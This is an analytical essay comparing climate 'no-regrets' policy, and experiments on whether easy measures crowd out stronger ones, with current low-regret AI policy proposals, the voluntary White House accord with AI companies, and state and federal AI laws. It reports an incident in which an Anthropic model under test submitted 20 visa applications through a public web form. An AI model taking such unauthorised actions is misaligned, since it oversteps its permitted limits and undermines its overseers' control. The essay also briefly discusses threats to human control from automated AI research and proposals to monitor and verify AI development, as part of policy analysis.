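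European tax laws needed the consent of all twelve member states. Britain objected to any European role in setting taxes, and Spain and other poorer members feared that higher energy prices would slow their growth. In December 1994 the heads of government gave up on a common tax and left each country to decide for itself. Finland, Norway and Sweden had introduced carbon taxes by 1991, with concessions for industry, so voters in some countries would accept them. But the member states could not agree on a common one, even without an American-style "no regrets" policy to hinder it.

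The United States had some influence on this failure. The Commission had made the tax conditional on similar measures in other industrialized countries, and nobody expected Washington to adopt any, so the American refusal gave European opponents an excuse. This influence came from the refusal itself, and the cheap measures the administration offered alongside it made little difference.

The voting rule also mattered, because a measure that lacks the votes under one procedure can pass under another. In 2003 the European Union adopted a system of tradable emission permits under environmental law, which did not require unanimity.

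### Easy policies against hard ones

Researchers can't observe what Americans would have supported if nobody had offered them cheap measures, but they can test a small version of the question by offering a modest policy to some people at random and not to others. If support for a stronger policy is lower among those who receive the offer, the offer has crowded out some of that support.

In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) asked 201 Americans recruited online to imagine that they were policymakers. Everyone read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge", a policy that changes how a choice is presented without restricting the options. This nudge would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Half of the participants could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent of them adopted the tax. The others could adopt the tax,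 the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 percent of them adopted the tax, with or without the nudge.

The effect was smaller when Hagmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with 800 people. Support for the tax fell from 72 to 63 percent, or from 46 to 38 percent when the description stressed the tax's effect on household costs. Neither fall was statistically significant on its own. In another experiment, with 802 people, support fell from 45 to 26 percent when the green energy nudge was available. A nudge to save for retirement made no difference, which suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

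Policy experience did little to prevent the nudge from reducing support for the carbon tax. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on policy in some way, 76 percent supported the tax if they considered it first and 59 percent if they considered the nudge first. Hagmann and colleagues put the average effect across their environmental experiments at 0.30 standard deviations, or roughly 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly.

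They also found two ways to remove the effect. In the last experiment, considering the nudge first reduced support for the tax from 70 to 60 percent. But support was 72 percent when participants read that the nudge would do little about total emissions, and 73 percent when they read that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. The nudge stayed as popular as before, so people can evidently support an easy measure they know is small and still want a stronger one.

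Americans in the 1990s did not get that kind of information. The first Bush administration's forecast of stable emissions counted the CFC phase-out, and Clinton's officials projected far larger savings from voluntary programs than experience justified. If Hagmann and colleagues are right about the mechanism, these optimistic figures made crowding out more likely.

Voluntary action by companies can have a similar effect. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. In all three groups, fairly modest voluntary programs reduced demand for strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The American programs of the 1990s fell far short of full participation, so they probably reassured people less than an industry-wide agreement would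 have.

A company that expects regulation has a reason to volunteer for something milder. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, the possibility of such self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Some delay may therefore be worth accepting if companies actually reduce the harm, but the voluntary programs of the 1990s reduced it only a little.

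### Does doing your own part have the same effect?

Researchers have also looked at private actions, such as saving electricity at home. The results are weaker and more mixed.

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government urged people to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to mark. Those who got the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions…* (2017). The effect did not depend on political ideology. Werfel thinks the list made people feel they had done enough. When he asked about only one easy action, the difference was not statistically significant, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps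 to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating Spillover*, tested a similar checklist in the United States. In their first study, with 3,182 people, it slightly reduced support for a carbon tax. In their second, with 1,599, support was 45 percent with the checklist and just under 50 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Across both studies, the checklist reduced support by 0.12 standard deviations, less than half the effect Hagmann and colleagues found for a competing policy. The reduction appeared only when the tax was described as a cost to individuals, and the checklist had no measurable effect when the tax was to fall on industry. When participants in the second study completed the checklist and also wrote about how their actions reflected their values and identity, support was 57 percent.

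That reversal makes sense if reminders have two opposing effects. In surveys by Karine Lacroix and colleagues, summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, reminding Americans of what they had already done strengthened both their feeling that they had done enough and their sense of themselves as environmentalists. The first should lower support for a costly policy, and the second should raise it. Which effect is stronger can differ between groups. *Priming for Individual Energy Efficiency Action Crowds Out Support for National Climate Change Policy* (2022) found lower support for national climate policy among people in the agricultural sector after researchers had prompted them to think about cheap ways to cut their emissions.

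The best study to find no sign that modest measures weaken support for stronger ones took place before a real vote. *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,051 people in Switzerland in the weeks before a referendum on a climate law. Each participant chose one of two funds in which to invest 1,000 Swiss francs, and the researchers made the investment for ten people picked at random. Some participants learned that one fund was a climate fund, and 76 percent of them chose it, compared with 30 percent of those who saw only financial information. Everyone could then donate part of any payout to the campaign for or against the law. Net donations in favor averaged slightly more among people who knew about the climate fund (35 francs) than among those who didn't (31 francs), but the difference was not statistically significant. The published version,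 *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), adds a British experiment with similar results and suggests that the chance to invest may slightly increase support for climate policy.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of measures. Contributing to a climate fund and turning off a lamp are personal actions, while the renewable electricity nudge was a government policy that people could choose instead of a tax. No-regrets measures were also government policies, and officials offered them in response to demands for targets. The experiments by Hagmann and colleagues and by Malhotra and colleagues are therefore closer to the American case, and they found clearer effects. However, the choices in Hagmann's experiments were hypothetical, and participants made them in a survey lasting a few minutes.

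Even a real 15-point drop in support changes a decision only if support was near the threshold needed. A drop from 60 to 45 percent defeats a measure that needs a majority, but a measure with 40 percent support would have failed anyway. In 1990, a few White House officials made the decision, and public opinion reached them only indirectly. Crowding out more plausibly explains why voters and members of Congress didn't press harder after 1993, though nobody measured this at the time.

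### When easy measures lead to harder ones

Easy measures can also make hard ones more likely, an effect that political scientists and economists study as policy sequencing. In *Policy Sequencing Toward Decarbonization* (2017), Meckling, Sterner and Wagner recommend that governments support clean technology first and put a price on carbon later, when the technology is cheaper and its producers have political influence. In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), Pahle and colleagues list barriers that an early policy can lower, including the cost of cutting emissions, opposition from groups that expect to lose, and weak public institutions.

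German wind power fits this pattern. A 1990 law required utilities to buy renewable electricity at a generous price. When the government tried to cut the payments in 1997, wind companies, farmers and the metalworkers' union demonstrated in Bonn, and the payments largely survived. In 2000 parliament replaced the law with a stronger one that guaranteed prices for twenty years. California similarly had a growing clean energy industry ten years after Kyoto, and the industry's investors helped defend the state's 2006 climate law in a 2010 referendum. Heeb and colleagues note that 62 percent of voters sided with the law.

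But the German law was not a no-regrets measure. Electricity customers paid more than the market price from the beginning, and a government that refused every measure with a net cost would have refused this one. The law created a wind industry with a reason to fight for the next law. Green Lights did little to create that kind of support, because the lighting companies that joined it had more to gain from another lighting program than from an emissions target.

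Adopting low-carbon technology may directly change a household's opinions. Gao (2019) found that people who adopted it became more concerned about climate change, but more concern doesn't necessarily mean support for a tax.

### One country, two results

Switzerland tried both paths under a single law, the CO2 Act of 1999. The act gave priority to voluntary measures and aimed to cut emissions by 2010 to 15 percent below 1990 levels for heating fuels and 8 percent below for motor fuels. The government could introduce a levy on carbon dioxide if voluntary measures were not going to meet these goals.

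The easy measures led to a much stricter one. They weren't enough for heating fuels, so the government introduced the levy in 2008 at 12 francs per ton of carbon dioxide. The rules tied the rate to emissions, and it rose to 36 francs in 2010 and kept rising as the country missed later goals. In June 2021, 51.6 percent of voters rejected a stricter climate law. The levy still rose from 96 to 120 francs the next January, because the old law already required an increase if emissions were too high.

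For motor fuels, however, the government accepted a voluntary charge in place of the levy. Oil importers offered this "climate cent" in 2005. It was a charge of 1.5 centimes per liter of gasoline or diesel to pay for emissions cuts in Switzerland and abroad. A liter of gasoline produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the charge came to between 6 and 7 francs per ton, about half the levy's starting rate. Emissions from motor fuels stayed above their 1990 level. The importers could buy enough reductions elsewhere to satisfy the government, but drivers never paid the levy that heating customers did.

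The comparison is imperfect because drivers are a powerful group, and a high fuel tax would also have sent some of them across the border to fill up. Still, within the same country and under the same law and government, the modest measure was a starting point for stronger action in one sector and came close to being a limit in the other, where an industry's offer had replaced the next step.

### What makes a floor more likely

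Stating the next step helps because people can then compare the first step with it. Raimi (2021), in *How to Encourage Pro-Environmental Behaviors Without Crowding Out Public Support for Climate Policies*, recommends presenting small actions as steps toward the larger goal of limiting climate change. Diplomats did this for the ozone layer when they attached a resolution on a binding protocol to the Vienna Convention. The 1992 climate treaty also included a next step, a review of whether its commitments were adequate, which led to the Kyoto Protocol. The Bush administration promised to reassess the science regularly but never said what finding would make it accept a measure with a net cost.

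A plan to review a policy later is easy to ignore. Clinton's climate plan had a schedule of revisions, but the administration kept the same basic approach when the forecasts worsened. The Swiss heating levy had a trigger, a condition that brings in the stricter measure unless someone acts to stop it. With a trigger, opponents must assemble a majority to block stricter policy, rather than supporters having to assemble a new one to adopt it.

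Without honest figures, nobody will know when the trigger has been met. An administration that takes credit for every company's lighting upgrade will report progress until the national total shows otherwise. The final experiment by Hagmann and colleagues suggests that honest figures also reduce crowding out. They can be awkward for the officials who run a program, since Congress may not want to fund something its own managers describe as small. In the experiment, at least, people did not like the easy measure any less when it was described that way.

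The new interest groups a policy creates matter most over a longer period, after the officials who wrote the original plan have left. Chemical companies that had begun making substitutes for CFCs had a reason to want other countries to give up CFCs too, and in 1990 their executives helped persuade Bush to support the ozone fund. Someone who buys an efficient light bulb saves money but has no particular reason to lobby for anything afterward. Measures that create a new industry usually cost something at first, so a strict no-regrets policy tends to leave out the measures most likely to build support for going further.

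A legislature that isn't already willing to go further will leave a trigger out, so some of the apparent success of triggers may be due to the politicians who voted for them. But agreeing to a tax that might come in eight years is easier than agreeing to one that starts in January, especially for people who are confident that cheap voluntary measures will be enough, since they would expect to give up very little.

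## Which AI policies are now called low-regret, and by whom?

The AI policies that researchers now describe as low-regret would mostly prepare governments to act later, while leaving AI companies largely free for now. They include testing AI models, making companies report dangers, protecting employees who speak out and guarding models against theft. Since November 2025, four policy groups have published proposals of this kind: RAND, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and the Institute for Progress in the United States, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Europe. A few of their measures probably pay for themselves, which is the strict test from climate policy. Most are closer to low-cost insurance, though some may be expensive.

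### Measures for people who disagree

Low-regret measures attract AI policy writers because experts disagree about how soon very capable systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be. Disagreement about climate change made no-regrets measures attractive in the same way. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 on automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. Some observers expect this automation to speed up progress sharply and weaken human control, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that national security leaders need to be ready whether they are "bullish or bearish" about the technology.

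Support also crosses political lines. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the conservative America First Policy Institute, recommends that Congress make it easier for agencies to hire AI experts. LawAI and CFG want their governments to do the same.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they warn that capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI once companies automate AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing", or deliberately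 limiting how fast companies develop the most capable systems.

The signers asked for the ability to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They wanted governments involved because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

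Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, replied in two posts on the blog Noahpinion. They found good evidence that AI is taking over more research tasks, but less evidence that this will speed up progress or cause serious harm. They called slowing AI down "a drastic step" and recommended low-regret measures to prepare for those possibilities. The full list appeared on August 6 in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), a report by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The second post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, is a shorter version.

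One of their reasons for preparing was that if serious risks appeared suddenly, public pressure might lead politicians to pass badly designed or even "draconian" policies. They gave a proposed ban on AI data centers as an example. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay for LawAI, Winter and Bullock (2026) also warn that an unprepared government could regulate harshly or incompetently. This gives people who dislike regulation a reason to support preparation, even if they doubt that AI is dangerous.

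### What a measure has to pass

Fist and colleagues set five conditions. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating regulatory machinery that people are likely to misuse.

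The third condition is the low-regret test. Because of the word "or", a measure can pass by being cheap, even if it does nothing useful when the danger is not real.

Winter and Bullock care more about who pays. They want measures that place only negligible burdens on AI companies and innovation, with taxpayers bearing the cost. They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on being ready. This test is much looser than low-regret, because a program that cost taxpayers billions and turned out to be unnecessary could still pass.

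Winter and Bullock defend the spending by arguing that even a 5 percent chance of some good effect would justify it a thousand times over. That depends on how large the effect is. An $84 million program with a 5 percent chance of working breaks even if success is worth $1.68 billion, but repays its cost a thousand times over only if success is worth $1.68 trillion. Someone who expects AI to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which Winter and Bullock think is possible, might accept such figures, but a skeptic has little reason to. They acknowledge that their policies "would mostly be redundant" if AI progress stalled, so they are recommending a hedge.

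CFG's *AI Preparedness* instead tests whether a policy helps Europe in five possible futures. In "Plateau", progress slows, and in "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete for military and economic advantage. In "Diplomacy", an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate. In "Takeoff", AI fully automates its own development. Seven staff members scored more than forty policies for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each future, and CFG kept twenty.

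A policy can help in all five futures and still cost more than it is worth in one of them. Plateau is the future most like a false alarm. CFG describes high-security data centers as "useful" there, and says that an international AI research institute modeled on the physics laboratory CERN would be "still valuable". But it doesn't weigh those benefits against the price. Criminals can also misuse the cheap AI models that spread in Plateau, so some of the value that CFG finds there comes from preventing harm by AI.

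RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies, then ends by offering several "no-regret steps" as the "initial foundations" of a national strategy. The larger choice of strategy would still have to be made.

### What governments would do

Much of the American advice concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it $84 million a year, or about 25 cents per American. They consider this a minimum because managing a coordinated response to automated AI research would probably take "substantially greater capacity and resources". The Institute for Progress had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI. Winter and Bullock also want a larger CAISI and note that its British counterpart has roughly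 ten times the funding, but they don't propose a budget.

Fist and colleagues also propose spending $80 million a year to detect dangerous new pathogens by adding genetic sequencing to existing checks on travelers and wastewater. They recommend a highly secure data center for the most sensitive AI models. RAND researchers estimate that a small demonstration center would cost $37–50 million and a full-size version $277–345 million.

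Several of the recommendations concern verification, which would let rivals check how each other's data centers are used without seeing secrets. An inspector might rerun a small sample of a data center's computations, or use its electricity consumption to work out what kind of job it is running. None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people work on them worldwide. Fist and colleagues propose a competition in which teams agree to mock limits on their computers and win prizes for breaking the limits undetected or for catching another team that breaks them.

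CFG's list is much broader. It includes hiring AI experts at close to industry pay and funding research on AI safety, but half of its options go beyond AI. One would unify Europe's capital markets, which two well-known reports on European competitiveness had already recommended. Like the Clean Air Act in the 1991 climate strategy, this is something a government might do anyway. CFG gives it the lowest score for political feasibility and the highest for difficulty.

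CFG also warns against choosing only some of its options, because it thinks a partial program could leave Europe with scattered capabilities that can't compete. If so, a government has to consider the cost of the whole package instead of judging each item by its own price, as it could with lighting or tree planting. CFG doesn't give a total cost.

### What the proposals leave for later

Fist and colleagues would postpone pacing until AI research crosses a threshold of unacceptable risk, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. CAISI would help to define these thresholds. If one were crossed, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power away from the riskiest work and toward safety research, society's defenses and wider use of existing AI. Their proposal does not ask the government or companies to commit in advance to particular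 guidelines, so its trigger is weaker than the one in the Swiss climate law, which raised the heating levy if emissions were too high.

Winter and Bullock oppose a ban on developing the most advanced AI and a moratorium on data centers, which they consider bad policy and politically unrealistic, but they support rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. They also tell readers who want stricter regulation to back their proposals "even as you continue to advocate for more ambitious proposals", which invites those readers to treat the list as a minimum.

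CFG leaves stronger action open. Its verification research would make it easier for governments to agree on a pause in AI development, but CFG doesn't recommend one. It prioritizes politically feasible options and acknowledges that its list may omit important policies that face prohibitive political barriers, so a policy's absence from the list is not evidence against it.

Others think it is already time for stronger action. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep developing it at full speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws go further, writing that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent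 a catastrophe.

### Which measures pay for themselves?

The strict no-regrets test excludes the benefit of reducing the feared harm, which here means serious harm from AI systems much more capable than today's. Stopping ordinary theft, hacking or disease therefore counts as a separate benefit. If the feared harm included every misuse of AI, fewer measures would pass, because preventing today's AI-assisted hacking would no longer count. The line was clearer in climate policy, since a lower electricity bill is plainly not a climate benefit.

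The proposals give some costs but put no overall value on these separate benefits. The classifications in the table are therefore judgments.

| Measure | Main cost, and who bears it | Benefit if the feared harm never comes | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of new pathogens | $80 million a year, from taxpayers | Faster response to natural epidemics | No-regrets |
| Whistleblower protection | Some weak lawsuits and lost secrets, for companies | Earlier warning of ordinary dangers | Probably no-regrets |
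| Basic security for AI models | Staff and equipment, for companies | Protection of valuable trade secrets | Probably no-regrets |
| Security against foreign spy agencies | $277–345 million for one full-size data center, from taxpayers and companies | Protection of secrets and classified work | Low-regret |
| Government testing | At least $84 million a year, from taxpayers | Better choices when agencies buy AI | Low-regret, perhaps no-regrets |
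| Confidential reports to government | Staff time and the risk of leaks, for companies | Better-informed policy on existing AI | Low-regret |
| Verification research | Grants and equipment, from taxpayers, donors and companies | Little | Low-regret if the program stays small |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Lost sales, for chip and equipment makers | A larger American lead | Unclear |

The pathogen system is the closest match to efficient lighting, because epidemics can start without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a natural pandemic costing the United States $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, and the system would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.8 percent.

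Whistleblower protection requires little of companies except that they not punish employees who report dangers. Winter and Bullock admit that it isn't "totally costless", because former employees might bring frivolous lawsuits or use an overly broad law to take trade secrets. But workers can see a danger before any law has been broken. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning. A federal act already protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions.

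Security is harder to classify because it comes in degrees. The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers that are expensive to compute and that a thief could use to run the model. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop ordinary thieves. Stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to the public, so companies will probably buy less protection than the country needs. Winter and Bullock would start with voluntary standards and perhaps make them a condition of government contracts. Companies would then pay to meet the standards, though they could pass some of the cost on to the government in their prices.

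The secure data center also conflicts with the fully verifiable one on the same list. Fist and colleagues explain that equipment for verifying what a data center does can give attackers new ways in, so they recommend building the two separately, which means paying for both.

On reporting requirements, Winter and Bullock point to a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They estimate the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work of preparing the reports, which would have covered safety tests and security measures, although companies would do much of the testing anyway. Making information public can harm companies more, because competitors can use it. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how their research is progressing and think the commercial risks are manageable.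 But they oppose requiring this by law, and would limit mandatory publication mainly to how companies manage risk.

Most no-regrets climate measures, such as efficient lamps, reduce emissions as soon as they are in use. Government testing of AI models reduces danger only if someone acts on the results, and verification research matters mainly if governments agree on limits. Most of the value of these two measures depends on what governments do next, so the strict test excludes it.

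### Disputes over the price

The proposal to extend the American lead over China is the least convincing of the low-regret recommendations. Fist and colleagues expect tighter export controls to raise the American advantage in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold, and to add several months to the lead, which they argue would give the United States time to deal with risks. A commenter on Fist and Khan's first post objected that extending the lead presumably means continuing to speed up the companies' internal research, which the rest of the framework is meant to redirect. Unless the government is willing to use some of the lead to slow down, the objection is strong, and the policy could increase the danger it is supposed to reduce.

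The controls could also be expensive for companies. Chipmakers may lose few sales while chips are scarce, since other customers will buy whatever China can't, but makers of chipmaking equipment can't count on replacing their lost sales. CFG wants Europe to preserve its position in that industry and avoid "blunt tools such as total export controls", which could provoke retaliation or lead customers to find other suppliers. It proposes a European fund to compensate companies that lose revenue to politically motivated export restrictions. By contrast, Fist and colleagues want China-wide controls on an important class of chipmaking machines, even if Washington has to impose them without its allies' consent.

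CFG acknowledges that one of its own options, making Europe less dependent on foreign energy, materials and military protection, would probably keep consumer prices higher than in the United States or China. Europeans might still consider the added security worth the higher prices.

The disagreement about reporting duties was narrower. According to Winter and Bullock, no AI company that the Biden rule would have covered objected to the basic idea. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would have to report and how often, and stressed that the government must keep the information secure. Some conservatives objected to the administration basing the rule on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness.

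A more general objection is that a government with more power to regulate will be more likely to use it, perhaps too soon or for the wrong purpose. Winter and Bullock call this "a legitimate concern". They rely on elected officials to prevent abuse, and they left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could turn them against its opponents. When Bullock (2026) restated the argument in the newsletter AI Frontiers in July, a reader replied that expert agencies are hard to build when the president can fire their leaders at will. Someone who expects regulators to misuse their new capacity may think the harm would far outweigh the $84 million for CAISI.

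## Are low-regret AI measures becoming a limit on what governments do?

Modest AI measures have become a limit on what the White House will do, but not yet on what Congress or the states will do. President Donald Trump opposes binding federal rules and points to voluntary commitments by AI companies instead, much as the first Bush administration pointed to efficient lighting and tree planting. But Congress has not stopped states from passing stricter laws, and the three main federal AI bills of December 2026, none of which is law, would go well beyond voluntary measures.

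### Four signs of a ceiling

The climate dispute suggests four signs that a modest measure is working as a ceiling:

- officials or companies offer it as a reason to reject a stronger measure;
- it bars other governments from going further;
- nothing in it brings in a next step if it falls short;
- its supporters credit it with more than it achieves.

The first Bush administration's climate policy showed every sign of low-regret measures becoming a limit, except that it didn't stop other governments from doing more. The administration offered cheap measures in place of a target, never said what finding would justify more expensive ones, and took credit for CFC cuts that the ozone treaty already required. But Germany and Britain remained free to set targets, and California later passed its own climate law. Congress could override state AI laws, so a limit on AI policy could be harder to exceed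 than the one on climate policy.

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A sincere first step can lack a trigger for the next one because its sponsors didn't have the votes. Using a modest measure to argue against a stronger one, or writing a law that forbids stronger ones, is better evidence that low-regret measures are becoming a limit.

### The company accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

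Trump used the accord as an alternative to regulation. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and had promised earlier that day that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball describes the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose.

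The text of the accord leaves more room for further action, with the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Like Baker's list of climate measures in 1989, the accord could still become a minimum that later measures add to.

The accord also shares a problem that weakened the 1991 climate strategy, which is that it gives credit for steps that aren't all new. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, or had previously committed to them. An audit might still reveal something new, but the signatures alone don't show that the companies changed their behavior.

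In December the companies agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each is supposed to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. So a company could meet every date before anyone knew whether its controls worked.

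One voluntary measure has already become stricter, at least in name. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department had processed none of them. The next day, the White House task force on AI declared that companies must report and fix such incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation, but Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that its statement specified no penalties.

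The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules. If the report finds serious risks and the task force still recommends only voluntary steps, there will be a much stronger case that the accord limits what the government does.

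### What the June executive order allows

Trump's main order on the most capable models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, also relies on cooperation. It directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

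Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, a model that crosses the threshold only becomes eligible for a voluntary process, so the threshold doesn't trigger mandatory action. The order doesn't specify what happens if the tests find a dangerous model and its developer still wants to release it. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous for another reason might never reach it.

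Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using that section as their authority for licensing, but it does not ban licensing, and Congress could still create a licensing system.

The government may already be stricter in practice than the order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If companies already wait for the government's approval, the voluntary system has been a step toward licensing, although a company that refused to wait would not break any licensing law.

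### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't block a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, a year before he signed SB 53. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because SB 53 came after the veto, it can't have caused it. The stronger bill's failure looks more like a lack of support than displacement by the weaker one.

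New York provides better evidence of a limit, because California's modest law became the model for weakening a stronger bill there. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, still goes further than California's in some ways. It gives companies 72 hours to report most serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and creates a state office to oversee the companies.

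*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. This requirement could limit what governments do if legislators treat publication as enough. But it also gives regulators a written promise to check a company against, which they need for almost any stricter rule. The lead lawmakers behind three of the state laws called for coordinated pacing in September 2026, so they don't seem to regard those laws as enough.

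### When does preemption lower the limit?

A preemption clause, which makes a federal law override state laws, is the clearest way to turn modest rules into a limit, but its effect depends on how strict the federal law is. Suppose AI laws could be scored for strictness from 0 to 10, and California's law scored 4. If Congress passed a preemptive law that scored 3, the rules for companies in California would drop from 4 to 3. If the federal law scored 7, those companies would face a 7 with or without preemption, so the clause would matter only if California would later have gone above 7.

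Supporters of preemption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow many different state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and says a federal AI law should replace it. This is a serious argument for products sold in every state, but it is weaker for laws on catastrophic risk as long as states copy one another, as New York largely copied California.

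Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws but hasn't done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law to override them, but it couldn't cancel a state law by itself.

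In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its "sweeping preemption" made the draft as written worse than no law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", in a statement reported by ArcaMax. In the example, his rule would allow the federal law that scores 7 and reject the one that scores 3.

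Having the draft's preemption expire after three years makes it less dangerous, but that is a long time in AI policy. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and by early June the White House had gone from dismissing national security concerns about AI to ordering tests of AI models. A state that learned something equally alarming just after the draft became law would have had to wait nearly three years to regulate model development, unless Congress acted first.

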